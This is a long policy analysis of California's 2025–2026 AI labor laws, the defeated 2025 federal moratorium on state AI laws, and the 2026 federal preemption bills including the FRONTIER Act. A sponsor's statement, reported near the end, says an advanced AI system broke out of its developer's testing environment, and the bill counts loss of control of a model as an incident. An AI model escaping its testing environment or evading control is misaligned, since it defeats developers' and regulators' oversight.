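In September 2026, Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that California's unions had made their priority. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that labor leaders had warned that their support for any presidential run would depend on whether he signed the bills. The new laws cover issues such as firing, surveillance and patient care, not catastrophic risk. But unions have backed safety rules too. SEIU California supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, and the California Federation of Labor Unions supported SB 53.

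### What unions want

The federation has worked hardest on automated management. Employers use software to score workers, predict their behavior and assign their tasks. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, said that because of her hoarse voice, she had struggled with a program that scores her empathy. Drivers for Amazon Flex, a delivery service, reported losing their work because of traffic jams and locked apartment complexes, according to *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), a letter to Newsom from the federation and more than 30 other organizations. Unions want a person to check such decisions and want workers to see the data behind them.

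Job protection is a separate aim, because a company with fair human managers can still replace a whole department with AI. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed three job protection laws that Newsom signed in September. SB 951 makes employers tell workers more about layoffs caused by AI, SB 928 stops California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, and AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people.

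Performers want control of their faces and voices, and California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws for them in 2024. Under AB 2602, a contract can't give a studio the right to a digital copy of an actor unless it properly describes how the studio will use the copy. AB 1836 lets the heirs of dead celebrities sue over unauthorized digital copies.

Unions also want safer work. Supporters of SB 947, the federation's main bill of 2026, said algorithmic speed quotas in Amazon warehouses made workers skip bathroom breaks and safety measures. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have tried to keep a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but in 2023 and 2024 Newsom vetoed bills that would have required one.

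Labor rules and rules on catastrophic risk overlap most clearly in protecting workers from retaliation. SB 947 protects workers who use their rights under the law, and SB 53 protects some AI company employees who report dangers. A union can support SB 53's protections without believing that a catastrophe is likely.

Unions and safety advocates also both want human control over AI, but SB 947 and SB 53 address different risks. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said the new laws would help "ensure human control over this technology", and safety advocates worry about models that evade human control. SB 947 regulates employers that use scoring tools, while SB 53 regulates developers of frontier models. Most scoring tools are far too small to fall under SB 53, and an employer could comply fully with SB 947 while using a frontier model that could help someone make a virus.

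Workplace accidents are rarely large enough to count as catastrophes under SB 53, and control of likenesses has almost nothing to do with catastrophe. Job loss may be indirectly connected to it, if people who are no longer needed as workers also lose political influence.

### Why SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047

The blog Astral Codex Ten thought SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom was mainly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. It concluded that the union was "willing to support basically any anti-AI legislation", even if the legislation had little to do with that concern. In a separate open letter, more than a hundred entertainers argued that SB 1047 would protect everyone, not only artists. The blog saw a more specific interest in existential risk in that letter.

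The two letters represent different people. The union wrote on behalf of its whole membership, while Encode, according to Dean Ball, had recruited more than a hundred members to the campaign. People who join a campaign about catastrophe probably care more about it than the average actor, although Ball reported that some of these recruits dismissed the danger too. A few entertainers had been involved with the issue for longer. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for example, had spent years involved in effective altruism, a movement that helped build the field of AI safety.

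SAG-AFTRA's later record suggests that it is selective about which curbs on AI it supports. The union is not on the printed support lists for SB 7 or SB 947, the state labor federation's most prominent AI bills, although the International Cinematographers Guild backed SB 7. SAG-AFTRA's own 2026 bill requires advertisers to label AI-generated performers but doesn't restrict their creation. The union's absence from the lists is weak evidence, because it belongs to the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, and may have let the state federation speak for it.

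A simpler explanation is that SAG-AFTRA had little to lose by supporting SB 1047. AI had been a central issue in the 2023 actors' strike, and the bill would have restrained companies whose products threatened union members' work. It would not have changed how studios hired actors or made films. The union therefore didn't need a firm view on whether AI could cause human extinction to endorse the bill, and safety advocates can't assume that it will support the next one.

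### SB 7 and SB 947

State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both bills for the federation. They cover automated decision systems, software that produces scores or recommendations to assist or replace human judgment. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or fire a worker, or to cut off a gig worker's access to jobs (known as deactivation).

Late Assembly amendments to SB 7 removed workers' rights to appeal decisions, correct their data and sue, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025). The Assembly then approved the bill 45–17 and the Senate 28–9.

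About 70 organizations opposed SB 7. In the same month, nine opposed SB 53 or asked for changes to it, and six of those nine also opposed SB 7. SB 7's other opponents included hospitals, retailers, grocers, counties and dozens of local chambers of commerce. These organizations manage workers but don't train frontier models.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He objected to making businesses send notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and to limiting the use of customer ratings. He also wanted to see how well new state privacy regulations worked before adding another law. A year earlier he had likewise called SB 1047 badly targeted and asked for more evidence.

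McNerney's second attempt, SB 947, addressed most of these complaints but was stricter than SB 7 in other ways. The comparison below is based on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) and the Senate's analysis of SB 7.

| | SB 7, as passed in 2025 | SB 947, June 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to workers before an employer uses a system | Required | Not required |
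| Notice to job applicants | Required | Not required |
| Customer ratings as the main basis for decisions | Banned | Allowed |
| Predicting workers' behavior to make employment decisions | Allowed, after amendments removed a ban | Banned |
| Disciplining or firing someone on a result the employer can't corroborate | Human review required, but no explicit ban | Banned |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

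Business groups complained that SB 947 undid many of the amendments they had won the year before. They were right about the ban on predicting behavior. Newsom signed the bill anyway on September 30, 2026. It takes effect in July 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

SB 947 and SB 53 have similar histories. In each case, Newsom vetoed a broad bill, and its author returned with a narrower one that became law about a year after the veto. But the unions had more to offer a governor than the safety advocates did. Newsom was preparing for a likely presidential campaign and had recently visited South Carolina, the first state to vote in the 2028 Democratic primary. He may therefore have signed SB 947 as much because he needed union support as because the text had changed. Even so, he vetoed two of the nine priority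 bills, both meant to protect health care workers.

AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said the unions had overcome "a massive corporate lobbying campaign". In an interview for *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" and added that there was much more to do.

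### Labels for synthetic performers

SAG-AFTRA sponsored SB 1050, by Senator Angelique Ashby, which covers AI-generated characters that don't resemble any identifiable performer. The best known is Tilly Norwood, an "actress" created in 2025 and signed by a talent agency. Laws on digital copies don't apply to the character because it isn't a copy of anyone.

SB 1050 requires a clear disclosure when an advertisement includes such a character. Broadcasters and websites that receive a court order finding that an advertisement breaks the law must stop showing it where they reasonably can. Advertisements for films, television programs and video games are exempt if they use the character in the same way as the work does, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026).

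Advertisers' associations opposed the bill outright. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) quoted their argument that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech". TechNet, the Motion Picture Association and others asked for changes, such as requiring a label only when an ad was likely to deceive people about the product. That change would have defeated much of the union's purpose, because an AI-generated performer can replace an actor without misleading anyone about the product.

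The Senate passed the bill 38–0, and Newsom signed it at the union's headquarters on September 16. SAG-AFTRA had already won stronger protections for actors from the film and television studios. The union's 2026 contract with them bars synthetic performers unless they add significant value to a production, and studios must bargain with the union before using one. The new law also covers advertisers that have not signed a union contract.

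### Whether safety groups returned the support

None of the groups that sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53 is on the printed support lists for SB 7, SB 947, SB 1050 or the copyright bill AB 412. This includes Economic Security California Action, whose concerns are closest to labor's. None of them signed the October 2025 letter asking Newsom to approve SB 7 either, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several research and privacy groups did.

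Encode or the Secure AI Project may have helped privately, which the lists wouldn't record. They may also have considered workplace software outside their expertise, or had too few staff to follow every AI bill. But signing a joint letter takes little effort, and SEIU California and the labor federation had both endorsed SB 53 shortly before the letter on SB 7. This record won't help safety advocates persuade unions to use their political influence for the next safety rule rather than just endorse it.

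Individual legislators did more to connect the two causes. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, voted for SB 7 on the Senate floor and for SB 947 in committee. McNerney also wrote SB 813, the certification bill that stalled in 2025 and that Newsom signed in September 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026), the law made California the first state to require assessments by independent verification organizations.

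### Data centers and company partnerships

Unions have conflicting interests in data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers build these centers, and North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of construction unions within the AFL-CIO, has welcomed the work. A finished data center needs few permanent staff, so construction workers benefit mainly if companies keep starting new ones. Call-center workers may fear this expansion because more computing power makes their jobs cheaper to automate.

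In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national pause on building data centers, partly to protect jobs. The pause would have immediately taken work from construction union members and saved an uncertain number of jobs elsewhere.

This conflict exists inside some unions too. The Teamsters co-sponsored SB 947, but they also belong to North America's Building Trades Unions because some of their members drive trucks for construction projects. SMART, a union of sheet metal and transportation workers, has members who install ventilation in data centers, but its Transportation Division supported SB 7 and SB 947.

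Construction unions have little reason to oppose a law like SB 53, since requiring companies to publish safety plans doesn't stop construction. They would have much more reason to oppose a rule that stopped companies from training larger models. California's records contain only hints of such a conflict. A council of ironworkers' unions dropped off SB 1047's list of supporters, and no building-trades council is on the lists for SB 7 or SB 947. The Associated General Contractors of California, which represents construction companies, opposed both of the later bills, but it may only have been protecting its members as employers.

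Some unions also work with AI companies. The AFL-CIO announced a partnership with Microsoft in 2023, partly to bring workers' views into the development of AI. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers announced a training academy for teachers with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union's California affiliate sponsored AB 2148, the law that reserves public school jobs for people. Teaching members to use AI is consistent with trying to stop AI from replacing them. Company money could make a union slower to criticize its partner, but after the AFL-CIO partnered with Microsoft, Shuler still celebrated the 2026 laws as proof that workers could "take on Big Tech".

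### Whether AI safety should put work first

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that safety researchers focus too narrowly on misuse and extinction. The authors believe the greatest immediate risk may be that workers lose their economic dignity and control over their lives. They cite research that found online job posts for writing and coding fell 21 percent relative to posts for manual work after ChatGPT's release. They want help for displaced workers, royalties for people whose work trains AI models, and a broader range of people involved in AI policy.

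The job posts are weak evidence about employment in general, because freelance writing was probably among the easiest work to replace. But Hazra and colleagues also argue that ordinary people have some influence over companies and governments because both need workers. If AI did most of the work, people could lose that influence even if no model ever attacked anyone. Someone who worries mainly about humanity losing control could accept this argument without caring much about wages.

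Most of the new California laws would do little to prevent such a loss. An employer can comply with SB 947 and still replace all its workers with AI, and SB 951 provides information about layoffs but doesn't stop them. The laws that reserve teaching jobs for people offer more protection, but only in education.

Ball objected that if the safety movement joined unions and other critics of technology, it could become "just another generic left-wing cause" and lose its focus on catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten was more open to such an alliance. Socialists had accused safety advocates of exaggerating the dangers of AI to help the industry sell it, but the fight over SB 1047 showed that these advocates would oppose large AI companies. Astral Codex Ten also described socialist media's coverage of that fight as surprisingly fair.

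Politicians can also use other AI laws as a substitute for a safety rule. The blog accused Newsom of doing this in 2024, when he signed several less important AI bills but vetoed SB 1047. That risk exists whether or not safety advocates and unions work together.

California's unions didn't dilute the safety bills they endorsed. SB 53 gave labor seats on the body planning CalCompute but contained no rules on layoffs or automated management. If its sponsors had added SB 7's rules to get more union help, they would probably have had to fight the hospitals, retailers and counties that stayed out of the debate over SB 53.

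## How a federal ban on state AI laws was defeated in 2025

California's unions and safety advocates mostly stayed out of each other's political fights. In May 2025, Republicans in Congress gave them a common cause by proposing to stop states from enforcing nearly all AI laws for ten years.

### From a blog post to the Senate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute suggested a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. In early 2025, the Trump administration asked the public for advice on AI policy, and OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal law to override state rules. TechNet requested a moratorium only on laws about developing frontier models, to last until national standards existed.

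Congress went much further on May 11, when Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into his committee's part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The committee approved it three days later after rejecting an amendment to remove the ban (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). The bill set no federal standard to replace the state laws, although Jay Obernolte, one of the ban's main supporters in the House, had warned in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

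The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215–214. Late changes exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said two weeks later that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill.

Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps out provisions that are not mainly about the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition for getting federal broadband money. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, accepted this, surprising several lobbyists.

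She then reopened her decision, and Cruz weakened the text. In the new version, a state had to suspend its AI laws only if it took a share of a new $500 million fund. But a state that took the money and then enforced its AI laws could also lose its share of the existing $42.5 billion broadband program.

The offer would have tempted poor, rural states most. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the broadband program, but Obsolete calculated that Montana's share equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's only 0.3 percent. Supporters of the moratorium complained mostly about laws in states like New York and California, which could most easily have refused the money.

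### The opponents and their reasons

State officials were defending laws their states had already passed. Forty attorneys general warned that the ban would nullify rules against sexual deepfakes, AI phone scams and discriminatory rent-setting software. Seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders on June 27 to remove the ban, while praising the rest of the bill. They cited their own states' laws on copyright and on the use of people's likenesses. Their leader was Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, which made it hard for Republican senators to dismiss the group as enemies of the president.

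Child-safety groups organized early against the ban. Common Sense Media (2025) and three other organizations, including Encode, led 77 groups in writing to Congress on May 21. By the end of June, more than 130 groups had joined the campaign. They feared losing state laws on AI companions that talk to children about sex. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after using a chatbot, wrote that a moratorium would let companies release dangerous products "with impunity".

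Unions wanted states to keep the power to protect jobs. The Teamsters called the proposal a disaster for working people, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents more than 40,000 workers, warned of automation in ports, hospitals and the music industry.

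Consumer groups stood to lose the widest range of laws. Public Citizen counted more than 200 that the ban would probably override. The Electronic Frontier Foundation was worried about losing rules on robocalls and self-driving cars. It was on the same side as the Writers Guild of America East, even though the foundation opposed California's copyright bill AB 412.

Safety advocates had another reason to oppose the ban: it would have stopped states from passing rules on catastrophic risk, such as the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed during the fight. But advocates rarely used this argument in public. Encode's statement, for example, was about deepfake pornography and fraud. A blog post on the vote, *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, noted that hardly anyone had mentioned catastrophic risk, but defended this approach, arguing that people trying to stop a bad bill can use any sound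 objection, even one that isn't their main concern.

The leading AI companies mostly wanted federal law to override state AI laws. The exception was Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so quickly. He argued that a ban without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. He also proposed a national standard requiring frontier developers to disclose how they test their models. Anthropic was nonetheless a member of TechNet, a trade association that had asked for a moratorium of its own.

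### Populist conservatives

The populists were the most surprising opponents, since most supported Trump. Many distrusted technology companies because of how social media sites had handled posts about COVID-19 and elections, according to the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). The conservative lawyer Mike Davis called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for monopolies. Others objected on principle to Congress overruling the states.

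Some had religious reasons. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf interviewed Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room*, who regards trying to build something greater than the human mind as blasphemous. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said many evangelicals believed that God had given people a special place that no machine should take. But that May, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in support of speeding up AI "responsibly".

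Greene's objection came closest to the safety advocates' fears. She wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, and threatened to oppose the whole bill if it returned to the House with the moratorium in it. Her threat looked serious because the House had first passed the bill by one vote. In July, however, the House passed the final bill by 218–214, so one more Republican vote against it would not have defeated it.

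Bannon said he objected only to unregulated AI in the hands of four men, not to AI itself. One of them, Amodei, had also opposed the moratorium.

Populists who opposed the moratorium won't necessarily help safety advocates pass a safety rule. Those who opposed it to defend states' rights may object just as strongly to a federal regulator. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator who campaigned against the moratorium, wanted Texas to keep its "light touch" on AI. Senator Hawley is the clearest exception. In September 2025 he and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for evaluation.

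### The offer to Senator Blackburn

Senate Democrats had 47 votes and needed 51 to strike the moratorium, so they had to win over four Republicans. Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky were already opposed. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most outspoken of the rest.

Nashville is the center of the country music business, and Blackburn had long worked on its causes in the Senate. In March 2024, Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, signed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which the music industry had pushed for. The act added voices to the state's existing protections against unauthorized commercial use of a person's name, photograph or likeness. It also allowed lawsuits against companies whose tools are mainly for producing unauthorized copies. Musicians had no equivalent federal protection, so a ban on enforcing the state law would have left them with much weaker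 claims against someone who cloned their voices. Lee also signed the governors' letter against the moratorium.

On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, images, voices and likenesses. Blackburn agreed partly because she hoped Cruz would then advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

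The compromise could have split the opposition. It offered child-safety groups and musicians what they most wanted, but offered unions, consumer groups and safety advocates only a shorter ban. The child-safety groups were also the opponents whom politicians found hardest to criticize. Without Blackburn, the opponents could count on only 49 votes. Even if the moderate Republican Susan Collins had joined them, the amendment would have failed on a tie.

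The problem was that the exemptions, as drafted, applied only to laws that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), an analysis published that same night, argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, because nearly all the burden of a law against AI voice cloning falls on AI companies. A law written for a problem that AI had created was therefore most likely to lose the exemption. Arnold and Bullock, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, also expected that companies could sue to stop a state from enforcing its laws, so even a law that passed the test might spend years in court.

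R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which supported the moratorium, interpreted the clause differently and predicted that states would stretch the exemptions to regulate AI under other names. That was also possible, but Blackburn had wanted certainty for one well-known law, and lawyers already disagreed about whether she had secured it.

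The groups the deal was meant to satisfy rejected it. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written it without consulting child-safety groups, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The coalition of more than 130 organizations warned that the burden test would let companies challenge almost any state law. Advocacy groups also sent Arnold and Bullock's analysis to Senate leaders. Encode helped lead the coalition, and its work on both child safety and catastrophic risk probably made the two causes harder to separate.

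Davis and Bannon spent Monday, June 30, attacking the compromise. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon said he had called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she backed out. Davis also urged Trump's team to keep the president quiet, since a public endorsement could have persuaded many Republicans to support the deal. Cruz later said Trump had privately called the deal "terrific", but Trump made no public statement that night.

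Blackburn withdrew that evening. She said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove it. Her office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. The legal analysis, the pressure from advocacy groups and the phone calls all came within about a day, so it is hard to say which mattered most, but the analysis gave her a reason to withdraw that was consistent with her earlier statements.

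### Why the vote was 99–1

The Senate voted 99–1 for the amendment after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The moratorium had seemed likely to pass hours earlier, so the tally probably overstates how many senators had opposed it all along.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, said Republican leaders had planned a unanimous vote once they knew they would lose, to reunite the party before the vote on the tax bill and avoid making senators take sides in public. Chilson called the result "a really close win" for the opponents. He had an interest in making the defeat look narrow, but the evidence supports him. The Senate passed the tax bill only 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and few Republicans had publicly opposed the moratorium before Blackburn changed her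 mind.

The vote is even weaker evidence of support for safety rules. Blackburn had been willing to accept five years without any state rules on catastrophic risk, and withdrew her support only when the other exemptions looked unreliable. Transformer guessed that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Nobody can test that, but such a bill would have given parents, musicians and most unions little reason to oppose it. Transformer considered the result more a victory for critics of the technology industry than for AI safety, but credited groups like Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation with building the coalition.

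Guthrie promised to keep trying, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

### The defense bill

In November, House Republican leader Steve Scalise tried to put an override of state AI laws into the annual defense bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so an unpopular clause is more likely to pass there than as a separate bill. This time Trump publicly backed the effort.

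Most of those who had opposed the ban in the summer opposed it again. A group of 36 attorneys general warned in a November 25 letter of scams, chatbots that worsen mental illness and AI tools that engage children in "highly inappropriate ways", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Safety advocates now had more to lose, because Newsom had signed SB 53 in September.

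On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited the defeat to an alliance ranging from Bannon to Senator Bernie Sanders, and blamed the measure's supporters for again offering no serious federal standard in exchange for overriding state laws. Opponents also had more leverage than in July because a defense bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democrats, so the president's support made less difference than it might have in a budget bill.

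### The executive order

Nine days later Trump acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to deny states with those laws some of the money left over from the broadband program, which revived Cruz's idea of using broadband money as pressure. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California was the most exposed state because it had passed more AI laws than any other.

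A president can't repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade judges that a law violated the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal law. Congress had passed no law on frontier models that SB 53 could conflict with. The threat to funding was more immediate, though states could challenge that in court too.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill to override state AI laws, but told them to leave child-safety laws alone. As in the summer, this exemption would give the most sympathetic opponents a reason to leave the alliance. The order included no similar exemption for state rules on catastrophic risk.

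The order didn't stop the states. By June 2026, state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, according to a Future of Privacy Forum count reported in *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (The News International, 2026). The order may still have discouraged some legislators, since the count doesn't show what they left out of their bills.

### What safety advocates gained

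The alliance that blocked the moratorium kept states free to write AI safety rules. California, New York and Illinois all enacted safety laws after the Senate vote, and the House's moratorium would have stopped them from enforcing those laws.

The Senate's version might not have overridden the laws in California, New York and Illinois, because it applied only to states that took the new federal money, and those three could have refused their shares. The main loss for safety would then have been in smaller states, which had not passed such laws and might never have done so. Cruz's amendment would still have set a precedent, and Congress could have made the ban stricter later.

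The attempt to ban state laws may also have helped safety advocates in New York. Opponents of SB 1047 had used Nancy Pelosi's criticism effectively, and supporters of RAISE feared that the state's two Democratic senators would also ask Hochul to veto their bill. A political consultant advising opponents of the moratorium told Obsolete that neither senator took a position, even privately, because the attempted ban had made it awkward for national Democrats to side with the industry. This account comes from one anonymous source, and Hochul weakened the bill anyway.

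The alliance's victory in the July vote created no new federal obligations for frontier developers. Its members also wanted different things. Amodei wanted disclosure of safety tests, child-safety groups wanted limits on AI companions, the longshore workers wanted protection from automation, and some conservatives wanted Congress to leave AI regulation to the states. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," said Amba Kak, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*.

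Some of the ban's opponents were still open to a federal override. When Blackburn abandoned the compromise, she said that states needed their laws until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law, neither of which deals with catastrophic risk. In her 2026 draft, she tried to set out the long list of federal protections she wanted in exchange for overriding state laws.

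## The federal bills of 2026: safety duties in exchange for overriding state law

Blackburn's draft was one of several attempts in 2026 at the same bargain. AI companies would get one set of national rules in place of a growing number of state laws, and safety advocates would get federal duties that also covered developers in states with no safety law.

On March 20 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for what companies wanted, a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), praised the framework's urgency the same day but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". The framework only made recommendations, so Congress still had to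 decide what safety duties to require of companies in return.

### The Great American AI Act

The most serious offer came from Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft also covered incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

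In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people used the models. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would override AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. It said the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal standards.

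Americans for Responsible Innovation began running advertisements in Massachusetts against preemption before the draft came out. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called the override of state laws a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

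Both groups had backed Blackburn's draft two months earlier, although it too would have overridden some state laws. They were apparently willing to give up state laws in exchange for strong enough federal protections. Blackburn had offered mandatory government evaluation of the largest models, along with protections for children, and Obernolte and Trahan were offering less.

Trahan faced more resistance from her own side than Obernolte did from his. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) described opposition from progressives in her home state. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". But groups representing the industry also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan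 AI regulation bill* (2026).

The advocacy group Demand Progress organized a June 18 letter in which more than 130 organizations asked congressional leaders of both parties to reject the bill. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists signers including the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), Public Citizen, Common Cause, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Biological Diversity. The signers argued that the feared patchwork of state laws "has not materialized" because states had deliberately kept them similar. California, New York and Illinois have similar safety laws, which supports that argument.

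Demand Progress also claimed that the draft would stop the only laws protecting people from chatbots that flirt with children and from pornographic deepfakes. This was an overstatement, because the draft let states regulate use, which includes banning the distribution of deepfakes. But a law telling developers how to build a companion chatbot might have counted as regulating development, so child-safety groups had some reason to worry.

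Trahan told reporters on June 9 that something needed to happen that year and that she was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They dropped the material on education and the workforce and rewrote the rules for frontier developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Erin Houchin, one of the Republicans, pointed out in a statement from Lori Trahan's office that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

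The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (The printed text has "10✖26", which is 260, but the sponsors' summary gives the right number.) The bill divides developers into three groups, and each group also has the duties of every group above it in this table.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
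| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government; report regularly on risks from models used internally |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

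These tests would cover some developers with high spending and low revenue that the state laws miss, because a developer would need only $50 million in revenue over three years to count as large. A developer with no revenue would still not be covered.

The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, as they probably will, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

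Under the bill, the yearly auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own safety plan, and the licensed verifier checks whether a very large developer's plan is good enough. The bill defines a good enough plan as one that keeps a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Illinois requires only a check that developers follow their plans.

A verifier that finds a problem recommends corrections, and the company has 14 days to say in writing what it will do about them. The bill doesn't require the company to follow the recommendations, although the Commerce Department's rules could. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model.

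Verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits, because someone hurt in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct, which is very hard to prove. The developer would get no such protection. This near-immunity would give verifiers less reason to be careful, but a verifier could lose its license if the models it approved turned out to be too risky.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill still lets AI companies weigh a dangerous model's benefits against its risks and decide whether to release it. This objection is mostly right. A verifier would monitor a very large developer, but only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a release, and only if the danger were imminent. SB 1047, by contrast, would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases outright.

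The rules on incidents are stricter than California's. A developer would have 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report an incident to the Under Secretary, and 24 hours to tell the police if lives were in imminent danger. Unlike under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The breakout Houchin mentioned, which hurt nobody, would probably have qualified. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a report 30 days late could cost a developer up to $30 million.

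Besides preemption, developers would gain limits on the federal government's power to restrict their models. A suspension order would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last at most 45 days. Later orders would last 90 days each, and the Secretary would need new findings for each renewal. The company could demand a hearing and challenge a final order in court.

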